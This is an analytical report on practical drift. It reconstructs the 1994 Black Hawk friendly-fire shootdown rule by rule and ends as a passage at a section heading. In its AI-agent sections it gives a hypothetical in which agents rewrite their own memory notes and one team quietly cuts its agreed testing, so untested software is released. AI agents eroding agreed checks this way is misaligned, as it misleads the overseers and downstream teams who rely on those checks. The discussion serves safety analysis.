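# Practical drift in the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown and in teams of AI agents

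## The accident in brief and the terms needed to follow it

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser, and were part of the relief operation that the fighters were there to protect. The crew of an AWACS, a US Air Force radar aircraft used to track and control coalition flights, had both pairs under its control that morning. The fighter pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Russian helicopters that Iraq flew, and each fired one missile.

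The weather was clear, the technical systems appeared to be working, and the people involved were highly trained and experienced, according to Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, a study by safety researchers at MIT and the University of Victoria. However, when the lead pilot queried the helicopters by IFF (identification friend or foe), a system in which an aircraft answers a radio query with a code, he got a friendly answer for about a second and then none, and nobody has fully explained why. All but one of the AWACS controllers had served over Iraq before, but they were working together for the first time. Even so, neither the weather nor any obvious breakdown accounts for the deaths, and the operation's record up to that morning was good. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the military's inquiries by the audit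 agency of the US Congress, cites a tally by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff of more than 1,000 days and over 50,000 hours of flying without a major accident. An Air Force official who took part in the disciplinary investigations put the number of separate mistakes behind the shootdown at over 130, but that count does not explain much by itself.

In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook explained how an operation with so many safeguards could shoot down its own helicopters when nobody in it meant to. He attributed the accident to what he called practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Snook was an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, and had himself been a victim of friendly fire. To follow his explanation and judge whether it applies to AI agents, a reader needs to know who worked for whom over northern Iraq and what a few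 terms mean.

### The operation and its chains of command

Operation Provide Comfort began in April 1991, after hundreds of thousands of Kurds had fled into the hills of northern Iraq and the United Nations Security Council had demanded that Iraq stop repressing them. The United States and twelve other countries sent military units to bring relief. American, British, French and Turkish air forces then closed the airspace over Iraq north of the 36th parallel to Iraqi aircraft. Military documents call this no-fly zone the TAOR, for tactical area of responsibility. It contained a smaller security zone on the ground that no Iraqi forces could enter.

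Four parties matter for the accident. The Army helicopter detachment, called Eagle Flight, kept its Black Hawks at Diyarbakir in Turkey and worked for the Military Coordination Center, the Army component of the operation. The center had a forward headquarters of about twenty people in Zakhu, a village just inside Iraq. Black Hawks flew passengers and supplies there on most days and sometimes continued to Kurdish villages deeper in the zone. Their missions depended on each day's needs, so the Army could seldom schedule them far in advance.

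The F-15 pilots flew from Incirlik Air Base, also in Turkey. Their aircraft were supposed to be the first into the zone each day. They searched it by radar for hostile aircraft (the military calls this "sanitizing" the zone) and then circled overhead to protect the 30 or 40 other fighters that might follow. In a pair of fighters, the wingman takes orders from the lead pilot, even if the wingman outranks him. On 14 April the lead was a captain, and his wingman was the lieutenant colonel who commanded the squadron.

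The AWACS crew worked in a converted Boeing 707 with a radar dome on its back, orbiting in Turkish airspace just north of the zone. The mission crew had about nineteen people. The enroute controller handled aircraft on their way to and from the zone, and another controller handled those inside it. Crews came from Oklahoma for rotations of about thirty days. Instructors or staff stationed permanently in Turkey flew along on a new crew's first mission to explain how people really did things there. The planners had arranged this because, as Nancy Leveson notes in *Engineering a Safer World*, her book on system safety, they recognised that practice in the zone might move away from what crews learned at home.

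The task force headquarters at Incirlik oversaw all of these and had an American and a Turkish co-commander. Its air branch, the Combined Forces Air Component, ran flight operations. The branch's director of operations wrote the flying rules and directed each day's missions through a mission director on the ground and an Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS who could stop fighters from engaging. That officer sat among the AWACS crew but reported to the mission director, so the aircraft carried people from two lines of command.

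A fighter pilot's orders therefore came from the task force commander through the air component, the mission director and the Airborne Command Element. A Black Hawk pilot's orders came from the same commander through the Military Coordination Center. On paper, the air component also had some authority over the Army helicopters, because the military divides command into grades. The air component had "operational control" of the fighters and the AWACS, meaning broad authority to command them and assign them tasks. It had only "tactical control" of the helicopters, the narrower power to direct movements needed for a mission, while the Military Coordination Center kept operational control of them.

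In daily work, the Army and the Air Force communicated little. The Army's center was the only component not based at Incirlik. The headquarters communications center had no Army liaison officer, though one was available on request. According to Leveson and colleagues, nobody from the helicopter detachment had attended the air component's weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months before the accident. One cause dated from September 1991, when the European Command enlarged the Air Force's share of the operation and withdrew much of the ground force. The officer who had been the main link between the Army and the Air Force left during this change, and nobody took over his duties. Investigators in 1994 found no sign that the task force had ever updated its July 1991 operations plan to reflect the change.

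Leadership of the air component was also unclear. Its commander commanded two Air Force wings as well, and according to the task force commander, the director of operations was doing his job. Leveson and her colleagues conclude that helicopters and fighters had separate control structures that met only at the commander of the whole operation. Their conclusion does not quite match the organisation chart, where the air component had some authority over both, but it fits well with who actually talked to whom.

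### Written procedure, local practice and interlocking rules

Snook's theory concerns units, meaning groups that work by their own procedures inside a larger operation. The helicopter detachment, the F-15 squadron and the AWACS crew were all units. A written procedure is the official rule as headquarters issues it to all units. In Provide Comfort, two documents contained most of the written procedures. The two-volume Airspace Control Order gave the standing rules for all aircrews, who had to read it before flying. The Air Tasking Order listed the next day's flights with their times, radio frequencies and IFF codes, but for the Black Hawks it gave "as required" instead of a time.

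Local practice is what a unit has come to do in place of the written procedure, often for good reasons. For instance, AWACS crews passed other aircraft from the enroute controller to the controller for the zone, but had come to leave helicopters with the enroute controller. Leveson and her colleagues suppose that this saved effort, because the helicopters usually stayed near the border and two handovers for a short trip would have seemed wasteful.

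Whether a local practice does harm depends a good deal on the kind of rule it replaces. Some rules, such as wearing a seat belt, protect whoever follows them. An interlocking rule works only if two or more units each follow their part of it. Suppose a child takes one tablet every evening. Her parents agree to tick the kitchen calendar after giving the tablet and to check the calendar before giving one. The father is alone with her on weekday evenings, so nobody reads his ticks, and after some weeks he stops making them. This does no harm for months. Then one Tuesday he gives the tablet and goes out. The mother comes home early, sees no tick and gives a second tablet. The child gets a double dose because her mother still follows the rule after her father has stopped. If both parents had stopped using the calendar long before, the mother would probably have phoned him.

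Many of the flying rules depended on more than one group following them. The most secure mode of IFF (identification friend or foe), for example, gives a friendly reply only if the crews of both aircraft have loaded matching codes. The Airspace Control Order kept fighters above 10,000 feet over the ground and helicopters below 400. This rule left some margin for error, because a helicopter at 1,000 feet would still have been far below any fighter that kept to its own height. The order that fighters sweep the zone before anyone else enters had no such margin. A fighter pilot could infer that any aircraft he met on the sweep was not friendly, but the inference was sound only as long as everyone else waited.

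### Loose and tight coupling

A breakdown in coordination between units can go unnoticed for months when the units are loosely coupled, meaning that they affect one another rarely, weakly or late. Units are tightly coupled when what one does affects another at once, with no slack to absorb an error. The parents are loosely coupled on an ordinary weekday, when the father's missing tick affects nobody. On the Tuesday they are tightly coupled, and his missing tick leads the mother to make a mistake within the hour.

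According to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a teaching page on safety science, Karl Weick brought the distinction into the study of organisations. In a 1976 article about schools and universities, he argued that the administration has only a weak influence on what teachers do, and that this lets such places accommodate members who want different things. Loose coupling was therefore first described as something useful. In Weick's later definition, loosely coupled elements affect each other "suddenly (rather than continuously)", so they remain linked even during periods when neither affects the other.

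Tight coupling became associated with accidents through Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that it had helped to cause the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in combination with what he called interactive complexity, roughly the capacity of a system's parts to affect one another in ways its operators do not expect. In 1990 J. Douglas Orton and Weick objected to treating tight and loose coupling as the ends of a scale, with each organisation somewhere along it, and called this a "deceptively simple bipolar notion". Coupling can also change quickly. Richard Cook, who has written on patient safety, uses the phrase "going solid" for the moment when an organisation uses up the last of its slack and disturbances start to spread straight through it.

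The objection describes northern Iraq better than the scale does. Nearly every day, the F-15s and the Black Hawks were about as loosely coupled as aircraft in one operation can be, with different bases, heights and radio frequencies. Leveson and her colleagues note that F-16 pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet a helicopter, and that the head of their squadron went out of his way to get the Black Hawks' flight schedules. The leader of the F-15 squadron did not, because his pilots never flew low missions. Each man had fitted his squadron's routine to the traffic it normally met, and neither was careless. On 14 April the F-15 pilots came down to look at something flying low, and for a few minutes everything that the Army, the AWACS crew and headquarters had or had not told them mattered at once.

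### AI agents and their standing instructions

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text) that can use tools, such as a file system, a web browser or a company's database, to carry out a task over many steps. An agent team is several AI agents with a shared job and their own standing instructions. For example, one team might write a firm's software and another might test and release it. Each team is a unit in the sense above.

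Standing instructions are the prompts, memory notes and stored skills that an agent loads at the start of each task. They matter more to an agent than a manual does to a pilot, because the model itself usually does not change while it works, and the agent loses what it learned unless somebody has written it down where it will load again. Operators therefore often let the agent write its own notes. If an agent has spent an hour discovering that a server rejects a certain file format, a one-line note can keep it from having to rediscover this. But an agent that may add a line can usually also reword or delete one, and a note that began as a record of what happened ("the short test was enough") can become an instruction ("run the short test") by the next time it loads.

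Suppose an operator gives two teams one rule: the writing team runs every test before it hands software over, and the release team does not repeat them. The full set takes forty minutes and rarely finds anything. After some weeks, the writing team records in its notes that a quick check is enough for small changes. The release team's instructions have not changed, and it keeps releasing whatever it receives. Software that has not been fully tested now goes out, although nobody decided that it should.

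That case is invented, and its resemblance to the calendar in the kitchen does not prove anything about real agents. To judge whether teams of AI agents that each refine their own procedures would reproduce the mechanism Snook described, and how far present evidence can settle the question, this report draws on several kinds of evidence of unequal strength. It starts with the official record of the shootdown, because any theory of the accident has to fit that record. It then covers Snook's theory, followed by analysts who read the same record differently or doubt that "drift" explains much. Their dispute comes before the evidence on agents because it clarifies what the mechanism requires, and so what to look for in agent teams. The report then turns to experiments, where researchers control the conditions, and finally to observations of agents at ordinary work, where researchers mostly do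 not.

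## What the official investigations found, rule by rule

On the day of the shootdown, the Secretary of Defense ordered an investigation whose findings would be public. The next day, the commander of US air forces in Europe appointed an Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, which heard 137 witnesses and reported on 27 May 1994. Later accounts rely heavily on the Board's evidence and on testimony from the pre-trial hearings that followed. *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, written in 1998 by Eflein, an Air Force lawyer, uses both to describe the morning almost minute by minute. It repeats one of the Board's mistakes, which GAO had corrected in 1997.

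### From the border to the missiles

The times given here are local, three hours ahead of Eflein's. The AWACS took off from Incirlik at 07:36, and the two Black Hawks left Diyarbakir at 08:22. At 09:12 the helicopter pilots radioed the AWACS that they were crossing into Iraq. Six minutes later they landed at Zakhu to collect their passengers, and their track faded from the AWACS screens. Most helicopter trips went no further than Zakhu, but this time the pilots were taking the Military Coordination Center's new commander to meet United Nations and Kurdish representatives in Salah ad Din and Irbil, well outside the security zone.

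The F-15s took off at 09:35. At 09:54 the Black Hawks left Zakhu and told the enroute controller they were bound for "Lima", the code name for Irbil. He acknowledged the call and started tracking them again. But he did not know which town Lima was, did not look it up, and thought they would stay near the border.

At 10:20, the lead F-15 pilot reported his entry into Iraq to the controller for the no-fly zone (the zone controller). By then the helicopters had flown into mountainous country, and the AWACS had lost both their radar echoes and their IFF replies. Its computer kept moving their track across the screens at the last known speed and heading, but without the H that had marked it as a helicopter.

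At 10:22 the lead pilot reported a low, slow contact. The zone controller answered "clean there", meaning that his screen showed nothing at that position. Both pilots queried the contact by IFF, but neither got a lasting reply. The lead pilot flew closer and reported the contact again, and this time the controller answered "hits there", meaning a radar echo. If the controller had friendly IFF replies on his screen, he should have said "paints there", and Eflein thinks he may have had them. According to the Board, the AWACS began to receive the helicopters' IFF replies intermittently about seven minutes before the shootdown, then more often, and then continuously for two minutes. In the last two minutes, the fighters and the helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart.

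The lead pilot went down to look and flew past one helicopter at about 450 knots. By his own account, he was 500 feet above it and 1,000 feet to its left. The helicopter was flying 120 to 200 feet above the ground in a valley. He told GAO that he had looked for three or four seconds. He called out two Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman passed about 2,000 feet to one side, looked for two or three seconds, and radioed "tally two". He later said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as agreement that they were Hinds. The zone controller replied "copy Hinds". The Board found that at those speeds, heights and distances neither pilot was likely to have seen the Black Hawks' markings.

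At about 10:29 the lead pilot told the AWACS that the fighters were "engaged". At 10:30 he made one last IFF query, got no response, and fired at the rear helicopter from about four nautical miles. His missile destroyed it seven seconds later. The wingman then shot down the other from about 9,000 feet. Eight minutes had passed since the first report of a contact.

*Fratricide* (Owskey, 1996), an Army War College paper, has the F-15s taking off at 10:35 and the helicopters leaving Zakhu at 10:50. Both times are about an hour later than Eflein's, perhaps only because the two papers use different time zones, and the order of events is the same. Accounts also differ on who answered "hits there". Leveson and colleagues attribute it to the enroute controller, while Eflein, who worked from the Board's report, attributes it to the zone controller.

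### Six rules and what units did instead

The investigators found at least six points where a rule depended on two or more units following it, but one unit had stopped doing so or had never started.

| Rule | Written procedure | Local practice | Why it made sense locally | What it assumed of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFF code | Change the general code from 42 to 52 on entering the zone | Black Hawks kept 42 | Most trips went just over the border and back | Anyone who checked would already know who they were |
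| Radio frequency | Use the zone's frequency inside the zone | Black Hawks stayed on the enroute frequency | They had a controller there who knew them, and most lacked the fighters' radios | He would pass on what the fighters needed to know |
| Fighter sweep | Nobody enters before the fighters have searched the zone | Black Hawks flew to Zakhu at any time | Zakhu was close to the border and supplies could not wait for fighters | Fighter pilots knew that friends might be there first |
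| Hand-over | Enroute controller passes each aircraft to the zone controller | Enroute controller kept helicopters | It saved two hand-overs on a short trip | Helicopters would stay near the border |
| Flight details | The daily Air Tasking Order lists every flight | The F-16 squadron obtained helicopter details itself; the F-15 squadron flew without them | Only the F-16s flew low | The AWACS crew would warn the fighters |
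| Unknown aircraft | Report them to the Airborne Command Element | F-15 pilots spoke to the zone controller | The officer sat in the same aircraft and could listen | He would step in if he objected |

**The IFF code.** IFF has several modes, each a separate kind of query. Mode I uses a general code that many aircraft share, Mode II a code that belongs to one aircraft, and Mode IV an encrypted code. Pilots in the Black Hawk detachment did not know that the zone had its own Mode I code. They told GAO that they routinely used the Turkish code there and that nobody had ever corrected them. On the AWACS, the senior director, who supervised the controllers, did not know whether helicopters had to change codes, and several other crew members did not know that the crew was responsible for telling them.

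The Board's president, an Air Force major general, concluded that the F-15s got no Mode I reply because the helicopters were using the wrong code. GAO corrected this mistake. An Air Force task force had since found that, at the settings the lead pilot described for some of his queries, his equipment should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever the code. The Board's report omitted one of those queries, which he made while the AWACS was receiving the helicopters' replies more and more often. The Black Hawk pilots did break the written procedure, and their habit did not match what the fighters expected, but it does not explain why the fighters got no reply. Leveson and colleagues report the same correction but apply it to Mode IV, which GAO did not do.

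The lead pilot received the brief friendly reply to a Mode IV query, and his account of it changed. On 14 April he simply reported a positive reply. Nine days later he told the Board how short it had been and blamed an "anomaly" in his equipment. Tests of that equipment found no fault. The wingman's set could not display Mode IV signals from the test equipment. The crash had destroyed one helicopter's transponder, and the other was too badly damaged for the laboratory to tell whether it had been working fully. The Board's president suggested, among other possibilities, that both helicopters' codes "may have been loaded incorrectly". The commander of the US Army in Europe objected that no evidence supported this, and the commander of all US forces in Europe agreed. The sentence stayed in the president's opinion, and the objection was attached to the report.

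**The radios.** Four Black Hawk pilots testified that staying on the enroute frequency was their standard procedure. One was a commander and two were instructors, so a newcomer would presumably have learned the habit as if it were the rule. The task force commander testified that staff had presented it to him as a safety measure, because the Black Hawks did not have HAVE QUICK, the anti-jamming radio that the fighters used. The Board found that one of the two helicopters shot down did have such a radio, but that its crew would not have used it because it would have made talking to the other helicopter very difficult. The F-15 pilots could have switched to ordinary mode to talk to a Black Hawk, but Black Hawks were not on the Airspace Control Order's list of aircraft for which they had to do this.

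If the helicopters had changed frequency as the rule required, they would therefore still have been unable to talk to the F-15s. They might also have left the one controller who was used to dealing with them. Leveson and colleagues blame the commanders who accepted the enroute frequency as a safety measure without changing the fighters' procedures to match. They cite a book by the mother of one of the officers killed, which says that the helicopter pilots complained in October 1993 that fighters were locking radar onto them too often, and that they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighters. New radios came only after the shootdown. The Military Coordination Center's commander testified that his crews had reacted to warnings of radar lock-on by releasing decoys and flying behind hills, once with the task force's own operations officer aboard.

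**The sweep.** The accounts disagree about how the helicopters came to enter the zone before the fighters. Leveson and colleagues describe an official exception, granted because of the frequent flights to Zakhu. Eflein's evidence suggests a less formal arrangement. Two experienced members of the helicopter detachment, one of them its operations officer, testified that they had not known they needed fighter cover. On the AWACS, the senior director, the enroute controller and the Airborne Command Element all thought that the rule did not cover helicopters. The task force commander testified that he had told the helicopters in September not to leave the security zone without AWACS coverage, and in November not to fly at all without it, but that he "didn't address fighter coverage". The Board found that staff at various levels knew that helicopters flew in the security zone without fighters,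 which looks more like tolerance than a decision. In either case, nobody told the F-15 pilots about the practice.

The fighter pilots knew the written rule and relied on it. The lead pilot testified that he expected no friendly aircraft because the Airspace Control Order required the F-15s to enter the area first. The wingman had learned in briefings that a friendly helicopter would carry a red cross or be painted white for the United Nations. They saw a camouflaged helicopter with short wings that held extra fuel tanks. The lead pilot had flown in Black Hawks during an earlier posting with the Army but had never seen one with these tanks. If the F-15 pilots had been as casual about the rule as the helicopter pilots were, they would have had more reason to wonder who was below them.

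**The hand-over.** AWACS crews had no written procedure for handling helicopters in the zone, so they adapted their routine for other aircraft and skipped the hand-over. The crew also had to check the encrypted Mode IV reply of every aircraft entering Iraq, but many crew members believed this did not apply to helicopters, and there is no evidence that anyone checked the Black Hawks. More than an hour before the shootdown, a check at the border might have shown whether the reply was working.

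When the helicopters faded into the mountains, the surveillance officer noticed the H drifting on the screen with no track attached. He put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about it. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after 60 seconds. He later explained that the crew then dropped the H because they assumed the helicopters had landed, and a symbol in the wrong place would have misled commanders on the ground, who were watching the same picture by data link. Dropping it removed the last visible sign of the Black Hawks until just before the missiles were fired. Two instructors were aboard to help the new crew, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other was reading and napping in the rest area. Even at the consoles they might not have changed much, since their job was to teach local practice, which was to leave helicopters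 with the enroute controller.

**The flight details.** The Air Tasking Order listed the Black Hawks "as required", without times. Fighter pilots flew with a "flow sheet", a summary of the order that they strapped to the knee. Whoever prepared it left out the helicopters because a line without times was no use to a pilot. Without that line, the pilots could not check the helicopters' Mode II codes against a list. GAO reports that the Black Hawks were sending the Mode II codes given for them on that day's order, while Eflein writes that the order contained no IFF data for them. In either case, the F-15 pilots did not have the codes.

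The Black Hawk crew had filed a proper flight plan. Details of the mission reached the headquarters operations center too late for the staff briefings, and nobody passed them to the air component's schedulers, the mission director or the Airborne Command Element. Under the Airspace Control Order, if details of a United Nations helicopter flight arrived too late to print, the operations center had to pass them by word of mouth to the mission director, the AWACS and the fighters. Apparently nobody thought of using this procedure for the Army's helicopters.

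The F-16 squadron had the helicopter schedules and the F-15 squadron did not, though the F-15 squadron may have asked for them. At the pre-trial hearing on the AWACS officers, the lead F-15 pilot said that his squadron's intelligence officer had asked headquarters several times for the flight plans of unknown friendly aircraft, including helicopters, and had never received an answer. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, the two squadrons differed less in initiative than in whether headquarters replied. He also described an earlier scare in which his squadron intercepted a Russian aircraft that was missing from its flow sheet and identified it in time. The task force staff turned out to have known of the flight, and there was "a lot of screaming and yelling" about it at meetings.

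The missing schedules should have mattered less than they did because, according to the Board, helicopter crews normally told the AWACS crew where they were, and the AWACS crew told everyone else. This could work only if the controller who talked to the fighters knew about the helicopters, and the habit of leaving them with the enroute controller meant that he often would not. Flying without shared schedules was tolerable by itself, and so was leaving the helicopters with the enroute controller, but the first practice depended on a relay that the second had weakened. The two had developed in different places, so nobody had occasion to compare them.

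**Unknown aircraft.** The second volume of the Airspace Control Order listed six unusual events that pilots had to report as soon as possible, including an intercept of an unidentified aircraft. They had to report to the officer serving as Airborne Command Element, and to the AWACS crew only if he was unavailable. The Board did not mention this rule in its report. Its senior legal adviser told GAO that the Board had left it out deliberately because the officer had known of the intercept anyway, and that reporting to him "may not have been common practice" among F-15 pilots at the time.

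He had been listening, but he testified that he was still working out a plan in case the helicopters were bait for an Iraqi trap, and that he did not think the pilots were committed to anything yet. The pilots could take his silence to mean he had no objection, while he was waiting for a call saying they intended to fire. GAO thought it hard to predict whether a direct report would have changed the outcome.

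The accounts also differ on whether the pilots needed his permission. Leveson and colleagues write that the rules of engagement required them to wait for his approval. Eflein found no requirement for clearance before firing, and she regards its absence as a fault in the rules. GAO says the pilots had to report to him and he could stop them, which is not quite the same as needing his permission. The Board quoted a former commander of the air component who said that the officer "had no decision-making authority". The commander had left his post a few days before the shootdown, and GAO found that better-informed witnesses had told the Board the opposite.

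This is the only one of the rules that anyone had recently tried to reinforce. On about 7 April, two F-15 pilots were preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft when the officer serving as Airborne Command Element told them to stop, because the aircraft was outside the zone and might be bait. After they did not answer several calls, he ordered them back to their patrol point or to base. That evening several F-15 pilots asked him whether he was a "combat player". At the next meeting of detachment commanders, the air component's director of operations told the F-15 representative that the officer's word was final and that pilots must follow the Airspace Control Order. GAO could not establish that the wingman, who commanded the squadron, was at the meeting, though officials said that the whole fighter community knew about it. The lapse is hard to describe as gradual drift, because headquarters had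 corrected it aloud a week before the shootdown.

### Why nobody put the pieces together

Under the outdated July 1991 plan, the ground commander had to coordinate helicopter flights with the fighters, but he and his headquarters left in a reorganisation that September. The colonel who ran the operations center was also the task force's operations officer, and he did not know that the operations officer was now responsible for this coordination. The air component's director of operations did not think he had any responsibility for helicopters in the zone. His staff reissued the Airspace Control Order in December 1993, but they based it largely on the old plan and mentioned Army helicopters only in connection with flight altitudes. Pilots could not have learned from the current rules that the Black Hawks had separate rules.

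The task force commander, a general, was in a position to see all the units. He flew regularly as a passenger on the Black Hawks, and it seemed to him that the AWACS was following their flights well. He was also an active F-16 pilot and went to F-16 briefings that included helicopter schedules, so he assumed that every squadron had them. He was wrong because he happened to look in the two places where the arrangements worked. The commander of the helicopter detachment testified that the general told whoever he flew with that there was never a need to shoot at a helicopter, since none was a threat. But the general never put that into the rules of engagement, although Eflein notes that he had the power to make them stricter.

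He knew less about the F-15 squadron. No F-15 pilot served on his staff, although GAO records that he had asked for one several times and that the Air Force in Europe had told him it could not spare the post. Air component officials did hold a safety meeting in late February or early March about lapses in flight discipline, including near-collisions in the air. (Leveson and colleagues put this meeting a week before the shootdown, but GAO's witness, the Airborne Command Element from the intercept of 7 April, gave the earlier date.) The warnings included the near-collisions, the missed Russian flight plan, the radar locks and the ignored order, but they came up at different meetings, and the people who heard them had no reason to connect them.

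New AWACS crews could not have learned about the mismatches from their training either. The 14 April crew had done one simulator session instead of two before leaving Oklahoma, and some members missed it. The session used out-of-date maps and rules of engagement, and its list of friendly aircraft did not include Black Hawks.

Part of the danger came from a written rule that everyone had followed. Under the rules of engagement, a pilot could destroy any Iraqi military aircraft north of the 36th parallel once he had identified it, whatever it was doing. Eflein compares this with Bosnia, where pilots had to warn an intruder repeatedly and get permission from a headquarters in Italy. She adds that no Iraqi helicopter had entered the northern zone since the ban began, and that the last Iraqi jet had done so fifteen months before the shootdown. The Board's president thought that the lead pilot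 had acted within the rules, and that poor training had left some crews with an "oversimplified" idea of them. Eflein doubts that the pilot acted within them, since they required a positive identification and the passes were too poor to give one. If she is right about the rules themselves, units could have followed every written procedure and still left the helicopters at risk of being shot down after a single mistaken identification.

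### What the investigators could and could not establish

On 14 April the task force commander first appointed a safety investigator, who would have promised witnesses confidentiality. The Secretary of Defense's order replaced the safety investigation with an accident investigation, in which witnesses testified under oath and prosecutors could use what they said. The public learned more as a result, but witnesses had reason to guard their words. Leveson and colleagues note that the pilots' first explanations differ markedly from those they gave a week later. The lead pilot also forgot to turn on his cockpit recorder, which left less independent evidence of the intercept.

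The Board finished in 42 days, compared with the usual 30. It had both Air Force and Army members, an F-15 pilot as chief investigator, and enough money to film an F-15 approaching a Black Hawk at various heights and distances. The Army colonel who served as deputy president attended the interviews of the two F-15 pilots, but the Board did not invite its other Army member or its Army lawyer. The Board's president described a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force and ended with the mistaken identification. The legal adviser said the Board concentrated on command partly because it believed the task force's managers had let operations degrade. Neither the report nor the president's opinion discussed the F-15 pilots' discipline or how quickly they fired, and the Board never learned of the warning to the F-15 squadron the week before the shootdown.

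Families of the dead raised both matters at a hearing in August 1995, and Congress then asked GAO to review the investigations, but not to reinvestigate the shootdown. GAO interviewed more than 160 people. Officials of the operation said the pilots had not reported to the Airborne Command Element because mission discipline among the F-15 pilots was poor. The officials also saw no reason for haste. The Mission Director said the fighters could have gone back to Turkish airspace, refuelled, and returned before the helicopters reached the 36th parallel. The task force commander blamed rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots. F-16 pilots had made the operation's only previous fighter kill and all those over Bosnia, and two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. He thought that going through the chain of command would have slowed the F-15 pilots down and lost them their chance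 at a kill.

These officials had an interest too, since blaming the pilots reduced the blame on headquarters. But the Board's own legal adviser also thought the pilots had been unnecessarily aggressive, and their squadron's operations officer agreed in milder words. The wingman told GAO, "We should have taken another pass." The Defense Department accepted GAO's findings but maintained that they would not have changed the Board president's conclusions. GAO agreed, but thought a fuller report might have led to different disciplinary action.

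Two Air Force commands investigated 14 officers. The investigators of the AWACS crew collected new testimony and flew on an AWACS. The inquiry into the F-15 pilots and five headquarters officials, led by the pilots' own wing commander, relied on the Board's interviews and took no new testimony, so it had no answers to questions the Board had not asked. The wing commander charged the wingman with dereliction of duty and negligent homicide. A military judge then recommended dismissing the charges, reasoning that the lead pilot had probably announced the engagement before the wingman answered and had so relieved him of the duty to identify the helicopters himself.

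Only the AWACS senior director went before a court-martial, which acquitted him. Leveson and colleagues write that the charge was negligent homicide, but GAO's record shows dereliction of duty. Ten other officers received reprimands or milder letters, and three received nothing. After the 1995 hearing, the Air Force Chief of Staff added critical letters to the files of seven officers. He barred the two pilots from flying duties for three years, and three of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least three years. GAO found no sign that senior commanders had improperly influenced any of this, but it could not rule this out because the Defense Department refused to let GAO staff interview the officers who had run the disciplinary inquiries and decided on charges.

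### The first corrections

Within 24 hours of the shootdown, commanders had begun listing helicopter flight times on the Air Tasking Order. The times had been missing because nobody was responsible for supplying them. Commanders also tightened the rules for attacking helicopters, clarified what the AWACS had to coordinate, and required spoken confirmation of a working Mode IV reply before any aircraft entered the zone. Black Hawks got radios that could reach the fighters and white stripes on their rotor blades. The air component got a commander with no other job, and an F-15 pilot joined the task force staff. Several of these changes needed no new equipment, and one needed little more than a line on a form.

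In later reviews, an Air Force team made about 140 recommendations, and a joint Army and Air Force team made more than 40 after flying with the units in June 1994. An Air Force task force nonetheless concluded in September 1994 that the shootdown did not point to a larger problem in the service. It attributed the shootdown to two failures by individual crews: the AWACS crew had not given the fighters an accurate picture, and the F-15 pilots had misidentified their target. In October 1995, a second team assessed Operation Provide Comfort and made 166 further recommendations. By August 1996, the Air Force had raised the number of AWACS crews from 28 to 40.

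## Snook's theory of practical drift

In September 1994 an Air Force task force attributed the shootdown to mistakes by two crews. Those mistakes may explain the last few minutes, but not why the Army, the AWACS crews and the fighter squadrons had come to work in incompatible ways. Scott Snook tried to explain this in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He was a lieutenant colonel who taught behavioural sciences and leadership at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and directed its research centre on leadership and organisations.

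### One accident explained at four levels

Snook studied a single accident, using the investigators' records. He thought these settled the facts and titled his discussion of them "We Know Exactly 'What' Happened". This was too confident, since later writers disagree about matters as basic as whether the Black Hawks had permission to enter the zone early. But he wanted to explain how the accident could have happened. He mapped its causes and examined them level by level. For three of the levels, the chapter title listed by the bookseller Fishpond is the question he asked.

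Snook asked why the individual pilots misidentified the Black Hawks. He considered what they saw, what they expected to see and what they wanted to see, and gave about half the chapter to what they expected. Leveson and colleagues report that the Army had supplied the helicopter photographs Air Force pilots trained with, all taken from the ground, an angle from which soldiers see helicopters but fighter pilots do not. They also report that no photograph of a Black Hawk showed the extra fuel tanks on its wings, and that almost everyone involved had told the F-15 pilots there were no friendly helicopters in the zone. As for what the pilots wanted, they cite Snook's argument that a pilot in peacetime rarely gets a chance at combat.

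Snook asked why nobody in the AWACS crew intervened. He thought it was partly because they were a weak team and partly because so many people shared the responsibility that nobody took it. He wrote of "the fallacy of social redundancy", the mistaken idea that adding people to a check makes it safer. The senior director, the two controllers and the Airborne Command Element could each have spoken up, but each could assume another would.

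At the organisational level, Snook asked why nobody had integrated the helicopter detachment into the task force's operations. Any large organisation divides its work among specialised units and then has to integrate what they do. The task force in northern Iraq had divided its work well but had failed to integrate it in several places.

None of these answers is complete by itself. The pilots did not expect friendly helicopters partly because the AWACS crew did not mention any. The crew did not mention them partly because the enroute controller was responsible for helicopters, and no headquarters had given AWACS crews a procedure for helicopters in the zone. Headquarters had not noticed the gap partly because the units seemed to be coping. Snook therefore wrote a further chapter that connects the levels, and about sixteen pages of it set out the theory of practical drift.

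According to his publisher, Princeton University Press, Snook developed the theory using grounded theory, a method in which a researcher builds concepts from the case material instead of starting with a hypothesis. The researcher sorts and compares the material until one "core category" ties the rest together. Snook's core category was "practical action", which means roughly that people at every level did what their immediate work seemed to require. Because the theory came out of the shootdown, it would be expected to fit the facts of that morning whether or not it is right, so the shootdown cannot also serve as a test of it.

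Snook defines practical drift as the slow and steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure, a narrower meaning than some later uses give the term. "Slow" and "steady" exclude sudden decisions to drop a rule and improvisation in situations the rules do not cover. *Catch the Invisible Drift* (Leemann, 2011), a column for safety managers, blurs this distinction by applying the term to responders who change the plan at the scene of a fire or explosion because conditions do not match it. However, its account of how responders form habits is close to Snook's. Experienced people refine their methods from one emergency to the next, pass them on by word of mouth, and rarely write them down. A unit that works this way may be very good at its job, but other units cannot look up what it does.

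The definition also covers only practice and procedure, not danger or a second unit, so Snook needed more than the definition to explain how drift kills people.

### The matrix

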